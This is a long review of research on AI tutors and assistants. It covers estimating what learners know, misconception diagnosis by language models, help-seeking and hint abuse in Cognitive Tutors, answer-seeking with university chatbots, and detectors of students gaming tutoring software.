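The "mastery" figures from this method also depend on both what the student knows and how hard the question is. In one dialogue, a student correctly worked out the length of a line segment. The tutor then asked for the point that divides the segment in a ratio of three to one, and the model's estimate for the skill of dividing a segment fell from 0.62 to 0.35. The lower figure was a good forecast, because the student went on to divide the length by three instead of four. But it makes little sense as an estimate of knowledge, since the student had just given a right answer.

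Huang and colleagues separated the two. Their language model produces one number for the student's ability (θ) and another for the difficulty of the tutor's next question (d), and a formula from item response theory combines them:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-d)}}$$

The constant α sets how sharply the prediction changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted chance is 50%.

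This hardly improved the predictions, raising AUC from 0.649 to 0.653 on the Eedi dialogues. But it lets a developer see whether the predicted chance of a correct reply fell because the question got harder or because the student seems to know less. The estimated difficulty of a skill correlated 0.37 with the share of wrong replies on it, so the difficulty estimates are informative, but only modestly.

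The ability estimates are harder to trust. In the dialogue Huang and colleagues use as a case study, a student gets four of five questions about a diagram wrong, including the last two, yet the ability estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues interpret the rise as gradual learning with the tutor's help. It could just as well be that the model tends to raise its estimates as a dialogue goes on, and the student took no later test that could show which explanation is right.

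### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even perfect marking would miss some misunderstandings. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student working out (−8) − (−5). The student takes 5 from 8, gets 3, and adds a minus sign because there are negatives in the question. The answer, −3, is right, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. In knowledge-tracing terms, the student has a guess rate of 100% on the first question, and no number of right answers to questions like it would reveal the problem.

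Imran and Bulathwela studied 20,964 responses to 15 questions on Eedi. Each response included a short explanation that expert raters had judged. Only 343 responses, or 1.6%, combined a right answer with flawed reasoning, and two of the questions accounted for 71% of them. In both, a common mistake happens to produce the right answer. Someone writing a question can prevent this by choosing different numbers, but an assistant usually has to work with the problem the user brings.

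The study then tested whether models could find the flawed explanations. BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on responses from the same platform, caught fewer than 58% of the 61 cases in the test set. It had mostly learned to check the answer rather than the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, caught 84% and accepted 94% of the sound explanations. Because flawed explanations are so rare, it would still raise about four false alarms for each real case. Having Gemini reason for longer made its results slightly worse.

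A follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), also let the models reply that an explanation was too short to judge. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, caught 84% of the cases of flawed reasoning and marked another 12% as needing clarification, but it now raised about eight false alarms for each real detection. Describing the expected method in the prompt reduced false alarms from 25% of the sound explanations to 18%, but didn't help the model find more flawed reasoning.

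Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a flag should lead to another question rather than a final judgment. For example, the system could set the same problem with different numbers, chosen so that the suspected rule gives a wrong answer. Students who understood the method lose little by answering another question. The proposal is sensible, but Imran and Bulathwela have not yet tried these questions on students.

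A tutor's measured success also depends on whether the evaluator looks for a right answer or for understanding. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested five small open-weight tutors in over 5,000 dialogues and found that this choice affected measured success more than any change to the models.

### Seeing misconceptions that aren't there

Language models also make the opposite mistake. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 why the student had gone wrong in each of a hundred excerpts from online mathematics lessons with human tutors. The models could choose among five reasons, such as a slip in carrying out the right method or a wrong underlying idea, or say that the excerpt didn't allow a diagnosis.

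Two people labelled the same excerpts and settled their disagreements by discussion. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, the three models scored 0.52 to 0.60 against these labels and 0.76 to 0.78 against each other. The models made many of the same mistakes, so their majority vote was no better, at 0.57. A newer Gemini model at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.59.

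The models' most common mistake was to attribute a misconception to the student. The human raters withheld a diagnosis for 21 of the excerpts, while each model withheld one for only 9 or 10. In one case the recording cut out in the middle of the student's calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. A tutor that acted on these diagnoses would reteach things the student already understood.

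The human labels may also be wrong. Before the two raters discussed their disagreements, their agreement with each other was only 0.59, about the same as the best model's agreement with the final labels. So these models may be as accurate as one trained person reading a transcript. But the models tend to err in the same direction, so a developer can't remove the errors by combining the answers of more models.

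Skill at mathematics doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) notes that solving a problem and predicting how a particular student will solve it require different abilities.

### Wording and keystrokes

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) estimated people's expertise from their questions and how they typed them, so they did not need to mark replies. Forty students of chemistry, computer science and business used a chatbot for three research tasks, one in each field. Before sending each query, the students rated their own expertise on its topic from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The interface recorded every key press. The study collected 1,270 queries, about half from self-rated novices.

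For each word, the software calculates twelve numbers, such as the average gap between keys and the number of backspaces. GPT-4.1 then receives the query, these numbers, and ten other queries from the same person with the ratings the person gave them. It is instructed to start from the person's usual level and normally to move no more than one level from there. Hesitation on technical terms lowers the estimate, and a request for a definition usually does too. A question about an application or an unusual case can raise it, but fluent typing alone can't.

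Typing data helps most when the wording of a message is misleading. One self-rated expert asked the chatbot to tell them everything about two methods of scheduling computer processes. From the wording alone, GPT-4.1 classified this person as a novice who wanted an overview. With the typing data, it identified that the person had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, and classified them as an expert.

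| Method | Average error, in levels |
| --- | --- |
| Wording, typing and ten rated queries | 0.40 |
| Wording and ten rated queries | 0.49 |
| Typing and ten rated queries | 0.79 |
| Always guess "novice" | 0.95 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 1.16 |

Park and colleagues report that their method cut the error by 66% compared with the best earlier method. That earlier method is a weak baseline, because always guessing "novice" would give a much lower error, as calculated from the distribution of the students' ratings. Adding keystrokes to the wording of the queries accounts for only 0.09 of the improvement. The person's own rated queries probably account for much of the rest, since the software did worse with examples from other people. None of the earlier methods in the comparison simply repeats the level a person usually reports, so the study can't show how much the current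 query adds.

In a second study, 16 of the students returned and rated new answers to 522 of their old queries, three per query, on a five-point scale. Average satisfaction was 3.59 for answers written without information about expertise, 4.01 for those that used the student's own rating of their expertise, and 3.98 for those that used the inferred level. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

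So both kinds of adaptation pleased users, and the inferred level did about as well as the self-reported one. But the software needed ten self-reports to infer the level, each of which took the student one click. The ratings also measured satisfaction, not whether students understood the answers better.

The self-reports seem reasonably sound. On a nine-point quiz after the tasks, self-rated novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 points depending on the subject, while people who rated themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7.

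Keystrokes would be less useful outside the laboratory. The study's interface blocked copying and pasting, but many people paste text into an assistant, and others dictate. Tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also slow someone's typing. An assistant that took slow typing as a sign of ignorance would underestimate what some disabled users know.

### Asking the user

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had an assistant ask about the user's expertise before answering. They first tested whether GPT-4o could judge expertise without asking, by giving it each exam question five times and having it guess how expert the person asking was. Agreement between its guesses was poor, with a kappa of 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. On the second set it answered "unknown" 83% of the time. That is the right answer, because an exam question contains almost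 no information about who is asking it, though Cao and Huang treat it as a weakness.

The PASSING system fills in a form with five headings taken from the Dreyfus model, a 1980 account of how people progress from novice to expert. The headings include what the person knows, how they separate important information from noise, and how they make decisions. The system chooses from 13 strategies for what to ask and 8 for how to phrase it. Language models developed these strategies beforehand in practice conversations with simulated users, some of whom refused to answer. The system updates the form after each reply and stops when the form is full or it reaches a limit, asking 1.2 questions on average.

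With GPT-4o and simulated users, PASSING identified the correct level out of five 77% of the time on one set of questions and 87% on the other. The methods that couldn't ask questions scored between 16% and 22%, about the same as random guessing.

Ten graduate students in computer science and AI then replaced the simulated users. Each of them played all five levels, in ten conversations per level. PASSING's accuracy was between 56% and 77%, depending on the language model and the questions. This is a weak test of how it would do with real users, because the students worked from descriptions of how a person at each level thinks and answers, and those descriptions came from the same Dreyfus model as the system's form. Real novices don't work from a description, and they may not know how much they don't know.

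The comparison also leaves out the easiest alternative, asking people to rate themselves, which worked well for Park and colleagues. Until someone compares self-ratings with an elaborate interview, a developer has little reason to build the interview when asking "Have you worked with this before?" may be enough.

### Success with help

A correct answer is also weaker evidence of what a user knows when the assistant helped them reach it. When the tutor in Huang and colleagues' case study broke a question into smaller parts, the estimated difficulty fell from 0.67 to 0.36, and the student got the easier step right. AI assistants often give far more help than this tutor did.

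The parameters from the worked example (initial knowledge 0.30, learning 0.10, guess 0.20 and slip 0.10) show how much this matters. Suppose that the assistant's help lets someone without the skill answer correctly 90% of the time. After a right answer, the probability that the person had the skill is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = 0.30$$

The estimate stays at 0.30 whether the answer is right or wrong, because people with the skill and people without it are now equally likely to answer correctly. Only the learning step changes the estimate, raising it to 0.37.

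| Help before the answer | Chance of a right answer without the skill | Estimate after one right answer | Estimate after three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| A hint | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Nearly the whole answer | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The estimates in the last two columns include the learning step, and the value for a hint is only an illustration. As with copied hints in a tutor, a system that ignored its own help would reach an estimate of 0.98 after three successes, although the evidence supports only 0.49.

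Even 0.49 may be too high. The whole rise from 0.30 comes from the learning step, which assumes that people learn as much from an answer they were given as from one they worked out. On that assumption, 26 heavily assisted successes would raise the estimate above the 0.95 mastery threshold, though none of them is evidence that the person can do the task alone.

### A procedure for an assistant

An assistant could keep a short record of evidence in place of a label such as "beginner". For the person who asked about the p-value, it might look like this:

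| Topic | What happened | Help beforehand | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p-values | Read 0.03 as a 97% chance that the drug works | None | 3 March |
| p-values | Restated the definition correctly | Full explanation, one message earlier | 3 March |
| Programming in R | Found and fixed an error in a loop | None | 10 March |

The help column keeps the second entry from cancelling the first. The restatement came right after the explanation, so it is close to the 0.90 case above. Correctly interpreting another p-value a week later without help would be much better evidence. The assistant can't see help from other people or software, so "none" in this column means only that the assistant gave no help.

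An assistant should estimate a user's knowledge separately for each subject. The third entry is good evidence about programming but almost none about statistics. An assistant usually won't have enough data to track separate skills within a subject, as a tutor does. The 153 Khanmigo chats involved 164 different skills, and each skill came up only about seven times. A single user's conversations would provide far fewer examples of each.

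The record also has to preserve uncertainty. A probability of 0.50 can mean no evidence or ten mixed results, and an assistant should treat these cases differently, which it can do by storing the amount of evidence with the estimate. When a language model does the judging, the prompt should offer "not enough evidence" as an answer, and the developer should compare how often the model and human raters choose it. Cohn and colleagues' models had that option but chose it less than half as often as people did.

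An assistant should rely less on its estimates as they age. Students in Park and colleagues' study raised their self-ratings within a single session as a topic became familiar, and lowered them when they met something unexpected. Over months, people also forget some things and learn others elsewhere. One simple rule is to move each estimate back toward its starting value, for example by half the distance every month. An estimate of 0.92 that started at 0.30 would then fall to 0.61 after one month and 0.46 after two. The right rate is still unknown, and it can't be measured from the Khanmigo chats because they don't link one student's conversations to each other.

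Finally, the assistant should ask about expertise only when the answer would change its reply. It doesn't need to ask for the question about the abstract, because a novice and a statistician who wrote carelessly both need to hear that the 97% is wrong. But if the user asks "Which test should I use for my trial?", a statistician may want the name of a test and its assumptions, while a novice needs to know what the test does and what could go wrong. If the record has nothing recent on the user's knowledge of statistics, one short question is worth the interruption.

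## Telling requests for help that aid learning from those that replace it

A student who asks for a hint may want to understand a step or only to get past it. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon looked for this difference in records from the geometry Cognitive Tutor. Of the 53 students in their study, *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), 41 finished. The tutor prompted students to enter an answer, such as the size of an angle, and then to explain it by naming the theorem that justified it.

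Students went on to the last, or "bottom-out", hint 82% of the time when they asked for help with an answer and 89% of the time when they asked for help with an explanation. These figures don't establish hint abuse, because they include any student who read every level and still needed the last one. Reading times are better evidence. In a 2001 paper, Aleven and Koedinger reported that students viewed 68% of the earlier hint levels for less than one second, which is too short to read more than about four words.

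Students also often failed to ask for help when repeated errors showed they needed it, which researchers call help avoidance. After three errors on a step, they asked for a hint only 34% of the time. They also rarely opened the tutor's glossary, which explained each theorem with examples.

The tutor's scoring encourages some of this. Because a hint request on a first attempt counts as a wrong answer, an unsure student loses nothing by guessing and may get credit. According to *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, students' faulty ideas about help include the beliefs that asking for hints always lowers one's skill level and that making an error is better than asking. On a first attempt, both are close to the truth. But scoring can't explain why students kept trying after three errors instead of asking for a hint, because by then asking could no longer lower their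 score.

### Why students who use more hints learn less

Students who use many hints tend to learn less than those who use few. This doesn't show that hints do harm, because struggling students ask for more of them.

Suppose that a stronger and a weaker group of students each work through 100 steps, and that the log records whether they get the next step of the same kind right. In this invented example, a hint helps both groups:

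| | Steps with a hint | Right next time | Steps without a hint | Right next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger students | 10 | 92% | 90 | 90% |
| Weaker students | 50 | 50% | 50 | 40% |
| Both groups | 60 | 57% | 140 | 72% |

In the combined log, students do worse after a hint (57% against 72%) only because the weaker group got most of the hints. The same could happen in an assistant's logs. If the people who ask it for the most help with statistics know the least statistics, the assistant may have caused their lack of knowledge, or they may have come to it because they already knew little.

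Comparing students with similar pre-test scores removes part of the problem, but not differences that the pre-test misses, such as how much a student cares about geometry. A trial that changes how some randomly chosen students use help addresses both kinds of difference, and Aleven, Koedinger and their colleagues later ran two such trials.

### Rules for asking well

Aleven, McLaren and colleagues first had to define good help seeking precisely enough for a program to recognise it. In *Toward Tutoring Help Seeking* (2004), they wrote the definition as 57 production rules, like those the tutor already used for geometry.

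According to the model, a student should first take time to read the problem. If the step is familiar and the student has a clear idea of what to do, they should try it. If not, they should get help, and the less familiar the step, the more specific to it the help should be. A student who needs a reminder of a theorem should use the glossary, and one who is lost should ask for a hint. The student should read each hint before asking for another. After an error, they should try again only if they can see how to fix it. The program can't directly measure whether a step feels familiar, so it uses the tutor's estimate of the student's skill, and it treats very short times as a sign that the student wasn't thinking.

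Other rules in the model describe what students do wrong. Hint abuse includes clicking through hints too fast to read them and asking for a hint on a step the student has the skill to do alone. Help avoidance includes trying an unfamiliar step without help and trying again after several errors. Another group, hurried attempts, overlaps with systematic guessing.

Aleven and colleagues ran the first version of the model on existing logs, and it judged 72% of all student actions unproductive. How well students sought help explained as much of the variation in their learning gains as their performance on the geometry itself. But a rate as high as 72% is as much a reason to doubt the model as the students. Part of the problem was the model's rule that students should take time before every attempt. In the logs, fast attempts on steps a student was already good at were associated with large learning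 gains, so the team changed the model to allow them.

The rate also depends on what counts as one action. LearnLab, the research centre behind much of this work, reports on its reference page *Help abuse* that 36% of actions in a 2006 study of one geometry unit were help abuse. If a run of rapid hint requests counts as a single action, the figure drops to 14%. Someone who clicks through several levels to reach the answer has made one decision, but the log contains several clicks. The two figures imply an average of three or four clicks per run. Comparing abuse rates between two systems therefore requires checking that both count actions the same way, especially if one gives seven levels of hints and the other two.

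### What the Help Tutor changed

The Help Tutor runs alongside the geometry tutor and comments on how students ask for help. It compares each action with the rules and shows a message when the action matches one of the errors. If a student keeps trying a step that looks too hard, it suggests asking for a hint, and if a student rushes, it suggests slowing down. When both tutors have a message for the same action, the software shows only the more useful one.

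*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) compared the geometry tutor with and without this addition in the first of two classroom trials, which had 58 students. The Help Tutor classified 17% of actions as errors. Students who made more errors tended to improve less from pre-test to post-test (correlation −0.42).

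The second trial had 67 students and tested a larger package, which added a classroom lesson on how to seek help, with video examples. Students also spent about a tenth of their time predicting whether they could solve a kind of problem and then checking. According to Education Week (2011), students without the Help Tutor clicked straight through to the answer 70% of the time, compared with 48% for students who had it.

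Some of the improvement lasted. In the month after the second trial, when everyone was using the ordinary geometry tutor, students who had received the package spent 12 seconds on a hint before asking for another, while the others spent 8. They also tended to stop earlier in the sequence of hints, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Because the package also included the lesson and the self-assessment sessions, it's unclear how much of the change came from the Help Tutor.

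The habits didn't carry over to a paper test in which some questions came with optional hints. The students used the hints no better than the control group, although they gave better answers to questions about what a good help seeker would do. In interviews, students often agreed with the Help Tutor's comments but didn't like getting them.

Neither trial found any difference in how much geometry the students learned. Trials of this size would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of around 0.7 standard deviations, so they can't rule out a modest benefit. But Roll and colleagues saw no trend toward a benefit, and they describe the scores as virtually tied in all three units they tested.

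Roll and colleagues consider several explanations. The one that fits best is that poor help seeking is partly a symptom of indifference. Students who don't care about geometry click through hints and also learn less, and a message can slow their clicking without making them care. Another explanation is that the model was tracking the wrong actions, but then its error counts shouldn't have correlated with learning. A third is that the change in behaviour was too small to matter, but then the scores should at least have trended in the right direction. They also point out that the model checks only whether a student stays on a hint long enough to read it, not what the student does with the information.

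So a correlation of −0.42 did not mean that fixing the behaviour would improve learning. In 2016, Aleven, Roll and colleagues reassessed the research in *Help Helps, But Only So Much*. They still thought that help in a tutor could aid learning, but they expected less from it than before.

### When the last hint is a worked example

A student who goes straight to the bottom-out hint may also want to use it as a worked example, meaning a problem shown with its solution. Worked examples are an effective way to learn a new procedure, particularly if students explain the solution to themselves. The geometry tutor had no button for requesting one, so clicking through to the last hint was the closest option.

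Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, tried to tell the two uses apart by how long students thought about the hint. A log doesn't record thinking time, and some of the thinking may come after the student has typed the answer, so they estimated it in two parts:

1. *Before the answer.* They took the time between seeing the bottom-out hint and entering the answer, and subtracted the time needed to type it. For typing time they used the student's fastest answer, usually about one second.
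2. *After the answer.* They took the time the student spent on the following step, and subtracted that student's usual time on a step when they hadn't just seen a bottom-out hint. The extra time, if any, counts as reflection on the hint.

If a student typically enters the answer 8 seconds after the hint and then spends 12 seconds on the next step instead of the usual 9, the estimate is 7 + 3 = 10 seconds. Shih and colleagues used each student's median times because students also chat or look out of the window. The longest single entry in the log was over 25 minutes.

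Thinking time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain among 18 students using the ordinary tutor, and 0.41 among 19 students who also had to name the theorem behind each answer. In the first group, total time on the tutor had a correlation of 0.23 with learning gain. Thinking time had almost no correlation with the pre-test in either group, so it wasn't just a sign of already knowing more geometry. Students whose thinking time increased during the study also tended to learn more.

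The groups are small, and with 18 students a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.8. The objection to the Help Tutor's error counts also applies here, because students who care about the subject may both study hints for longer and learn more for other reasons. Still, the result undermines a rule that classes every quick jump to the last hint as abuse. LearnLab notes, even in its description of hint abuse, that students typically study the bottom-out hint for some time before typing the answer.

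The method also can't be used to judge a single request. Shih and colleagues excluded students with fewer than five hints, and their estimates become reasonable only when they combine many hints from the same student. A tutor could use these estimates to decide which students need a different kind of help, but not to decide when to interrupt a student.

The usefulness of a hint also depends on how much the student already knows. In *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments* (2014), Roll and colleagues followed students from one step to later steps that needed the same skill, and found that asking for help was associated with better later performance when the student had a middling level of skill. One plausible reason is that beginners can't yet make sense of a hint about a theorem, while students who have nearly mastered it don't need one. If so,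 a model that directs the least skilled students to hints most often is giving them help they can't yet use.

### Answer seeking in university chatbots

Students using a chatbot can just ask, without having to click through anything. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations with five tools in four university courses. Four of the tools, which supplied 400 of the conversations, were optional and designed to teach through questions, hints or practice. The fifth, in a computer science course, was an unrestricted assistant that students were encouraged to use for all their coursework.

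GPT-5 scored each student message for whether it explored the subject or sought a solution. It classified 66.5% of the conversations with the teaching tools as answer-seeking and 15.5% as exploratory. With the unrestricted assistant, 92% were answer-seeking and 2% were exploratory. Students resisted guidance about equally often in both settings.

The timing of use differed much more. Each optional tool had at least 41% of its semester's use in a single week. For one biochemistry chatbot, the figure was 59.7%, in an exam week. Use of the unrestricted assistant, which was part of the weekly work, had no significant peaks. Kobler and colleagues conclude that the setting in which students use a tool predicts their behaviour better than the tool's design or the students' preferences.

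Setting probably matters, but this study can't show that it matters most. The data include only one unrestricted assistant, which differs from the other tools in subject, students and assignments as well as in setting. The teaching tools also varied widely, scoring from 0.13 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 means fully exploratory. The unrestricted assistant scored 0.15. Design may matter too. The biochemistry students first used a chatbot that would give answers when pressed, and later one that asked only guiding questions until they showed understanding. Their resistance to guidance rose from 0.16 to 0.33, though they also used the stricter chatbot closer to final exams.

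The teaching tool that scored 0.13 gave medical students practice with past exam questions. It set a question, the student answered, and it gave feedback. Students who used it as intended therefore got the lowest score for exploration, below those with an unrestricted assistant. Kobler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a quiz tool needs a different standard. Software that tried to detect conversations driven by an assignment made a larger error with the same tool. It flagged 72% of the tool's conversations, while human raters flagged only 7%.

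The human ratings also conflict with one of the paper's main claims. Its abstract says that students with an integrated tool asked for solutions to verbatim assignment questions. But the raters saw no dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked across the five tools, and the results section says that students rarely pasted assignment text and tended to put homework questions in their own words. The paper also cites the early help-seeking model for a finding that 72% of help seeking was gaming, but 72% was the share of all actions, including attempts to answer, that the unrevised model classified as unproductive.

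The study still shows that students who had a chatbot mostly asked it for answers, even when its designers had built it for dialogue. It didn't measure learning, so it doesn't show how many of those students went on to study the answers they got.

### When asking for the answer is misuse

Suppose two people ask an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that finds a product's price from its code. One runs a shop and needs a price list by this afternoon. The other has a job interview next week that includes a spreadsheet test. Both copy the formula and leave after five seconds. Both would look like hint abuse in a tutor's log, but only the job applicant has missed a chance to learn something they wanted to know.

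The pattern counted as abuse in the geometry tutor because its problems were useful only as practice. People who ask a general assistant for an answer usually want the answer itself. Their request is misuse only if they want to learn the skill or have agreed to learn it. If one in twenty people who ask for a finished answer is trying to learn, an assistant that treats every such request as misuse will be wrong about the other nineteen.

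The best evidence that someone wants to learn is that they say so, for example by mentioning the interview, choosing a study mode or asking the assistant not to give answers away. Enrolling in a course that provides the assistant is weaker evidence. It makes the general purpose clear to both sides, but a student with three deadlines in one week may sensibly decide that formatting a reference list isn't worth learning. Kobler and colleagues allow that answer seeking may be a rational response to pressure. People also change their minds. Someone who wanted to learn on Monday may just need the work finished on Thursday, so the assistant should link the goal to the task rather than to the person.

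One objection is that people don't always notice what they are giving up. An analyst who asks for the same regression code every week for a year might have been glad to learn how to write it in the first month. That is a good reason for the assistant to offer an explanation once, but not to withhold the code. If the analyst isn't interested, the assistant should drop the matter. For someone who does want to learn, how much help to give is a separate question, which tutoring researchers call the assistance dilemma.

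Lessons about help avoidance apply differently to AI assistants. Someone who has failed at the same thing several times probably needs help whether they want to learn or only to finish, so an assistant can offer it without knowing their goal. But an assistant in a chat window rarely sees the failures, so a person who struggled for an hour before writing looks the same as one who asked at once. An assistant built into a code editor can see the same test fail four times, which puts it in much the same position as the geometry tutor.

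### What to log

A developer who wants to study help seeking should record each event separately with its time, and apply labels such as "abuse" only during analysis. The following signs are all useful, but it is easy to read too much into most of them.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time between one hint and the next | Whether the person could have read the hint | Whether they needed to read it, or understood it |
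| Time spent on a full answer, compared with the person's own usual pace | Over many answers, whether this person tends to think about them | What happened on any one occasion |
| Failed attempts before the first request | That the person is stuck | Failures outside the software, or why they didn't ask |
| Follow-up questions | That the person is still working on the problem | Whether they are learning or just collecting the next answer |
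| A stated goal for the task | Whether a finished answer would defeat the person's purpose | Whether the goal will be the same next time |
| A later attempt at a similar task without help | Whether the person can do it now | Whether the earlier help is the reason |

Follow-up questions are the most likely to mislead, because a long conversation looks like engagement. In Kobler and colleagues' data, the unrestricted assistant scored slightly higher than the teaching tools on a measure of conversational engagement, even though 92% of its conversations were answer-seeking. Satisfaction is no better a guide, since in a separate set of 100 conversations between students and ChatGPT, ratings of the replies had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how exploratory the students' messages were.

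If a language model does the labelling, it should judge one exchange at a time. GPT-5's label for a conversation (answer-seeking, mixed or exploratory) matched the human one 72% of the time when it judged each exchange separately, but only 19% of the time when it judged the whole conversation at once. The developer also needs people to check a sample for each kind of tool, because an average over all five tools would have hidden most of the gap between 72% and 7% on the exam-practice tool.

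Only the later attempt without help measures what the person can do, and a general assistant will seldom see such an attempt unless it sets one up. It could explain the formula to the job applicant and, a day or two later, set a similar problem with a different table before offering any hints. If the applicant solves it, the five-second copy on the first day did no harm. The assistant shouldn't test the shop owner, who never asked for it.

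## Detecting and answering attempts to game the system

Tutoring researchers say students are gaming the system when they get right answers by exploiting how the software behaves instead of thinking about the material. The two common forms are hint abuse and systematic guessing, such as typing 1, 2, 3 and 4 into the same box until the tutor accepts one. Gaming isn't quite cheating, because the student breaks no rule and only uses features the designers supplied.

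Students have gamed teaching software for almost as long as it has existed. A 1973 paper described the behaviour among pupils working on teletypes, and a high-school student later called it "sleazing". The name "gaming the system" won a contest that Ryan Baker held in 2003, as Baker recalls in *Gaming the System*.

### Gaming in five classrooms

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 who spent two class periods learning to draw scatterplots with a Cognitive Tutor. An observer went round each class in a predetermined order, watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, and recorded the first behaviour that appeared. This produced 563 observations, about eight per student.

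Observers saw gaming in 3% of their observations, and saw 24% of the students do it at least once. Students who gamed more often tended to score lower on the post-test (correlation −0.38). That correlation is about as strong as the one between post-test scores and what students knew beforehand (0.32). Chatting about other things (−0.19) and staring into space (−0.08) were more weakly correlated with post-test scores, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

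Weak students gamed the system more, so gamers' low scores might simply reflect that they started out weaker. To check this, Baker and colleagues compared the students who gamed most with equally weak students whom nobody saw gaming.

| | Students | Pre-test | Post-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamed most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Equally weak, never seen gaming | 24 | 7% | 68% |

The gap is large, but with only eight students in one group it could be chance (p = 0.10). The label "gamed most" is also unreliable. Observers saw 17 students gaming, and 3% of 563 observations is at most 19 sightings, so they must have seen most of these students gaming exactly once. The cut-off for heavy gaming was 10% of a student's observations, so a single sighting would put a student above it if they were observed eight times but not if they were observed ten times. Labeling errors like these usually weaken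 a correlation rather than create one, so they don't explain the correlation of −0.38, but they make the comparison of eight students with 24 much less informative than it looks.

Knowledge tracing ought to make guessing pointless, because only the first attempt at a step counts towards the mastery threshold. However, a tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move slow students on so that they don't fall too far behind. A student who keeps guessing can therefore reach the next lesson without learning the current one.

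### How to build a detector

Schools can't put an observer behind every student, so researchers build detectors, programs that label stretches of logged behaviour as gaming or not gaming. The work has four stages:

1. *Labels.* People decide which stretches of behaviour are gaming. They either watch a class or read text replays, which are logs laid out to show each answer, its timing and the tutor's response.
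2. *Features.* A program turns each action into numbers, such as how long it took and how many errors the student has made on this skill before. Baker's early detectors started from 26 of these.
3. *Model.* A learning algorithm finds the combination of features that best reproduces the human labels, or an expert writes rules by hand.
4. *Validation.* The researchers test the detector on data it wasn't built from. Baker warns against holding out single actions, because this shows only that the detector works on more actions by the same students. Holding out whole students is a better test, and holding out whole classes or lessons is better still.

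The quality of human labels limits gaming detectors and any response based on them. For *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models of Gaming*, Paquette, Baker and colleagues used the judgments of two experts who had each read about 600 clips from the scatterplot tutor. One expert found gaming in 29 clips and the other in 33, but both found it in only 19, so no detector could match both experts.

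Paquette's own detector is a set of rules. The team interviewed an expert and watched her label clips from the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, then wrote down what she looked for. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues list the rules in full in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*. For example, a pause of five seconds or less before an answer counts as a guess, and two answers count as similar if they differ by one or two characters. The detector combines such judgments into 13 patterns and labels any clip that matches at least one as gaming.

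One pattern is three similar answers in a row in the same box, with the first two wrong. It matches a student who tries 7, 8 and 9. It would also match a student who has correctly divided 42.45 by 2.3 but isn't sure how to round the result, and enters 18.5, 18.4 and 18.46. The pattern has no time limit, so the second student would match it even after thinking carefully between attempts.

### Moving a detector to another tutor

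In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues tested machine-learned detectors on new students and on a new lesson. The detectors were meant to identify students whose gaming was associated with poor learning. The researchers measured success with A′ (equivalent to AUC), which here is the probability that, given one student who games and one who doesn't, the detector can tell which is which.

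New students caused a moderate drop. A detector built on one year's classes scored 0.85 on them and 0.76 on the next year's. A new lesson was much harder:

| Built on | Tested on scatterplots | Tested on geometry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scatterplots | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Geometry | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Both lessons | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The observers had noticed no real difference between the gaming in the two lessons, but the lessons had different interfaces, so the same behaviour left different traces. In the scatterplot lesson, one of the best signs of gaming was a high error rate on pop-up menus. In the geometry lesson, it was a run of help requests on skills the student usually got wrong. According to Paquette and colleagues, later work did produce machine-learned detectors that carried over between lessons in the same tutor.

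Paquette and colleagues then tested a harder transfer, to different software. They compared the expert rules with three machine-learned models that used the same expert's judgments as features. The figures below are kappas measuring agreement with the human labels.

| Detector | Algebra tutor, where it was built | Scatterplot tutor | ASSISTments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert rules | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
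| Learned from sequences of actions | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Learned from counts of actions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both learned models combined | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Machine learning helped in the tutor that supplied the training data but not in the others. All four detectors did worst in ASSISTments, a web-based mathematics tutor where students first enter only the final answer, then work through the problem in steps if they get it wrong. Two detectors built for ASSISTments had scored 0.18 and 0.37, so the borrowed rules were a reasonable substitute for a new detector. The scatterplot figures are based on 19 gaming clips and the ASSISTments figures on 64, too few to distinguish 0.26 from 0.24.

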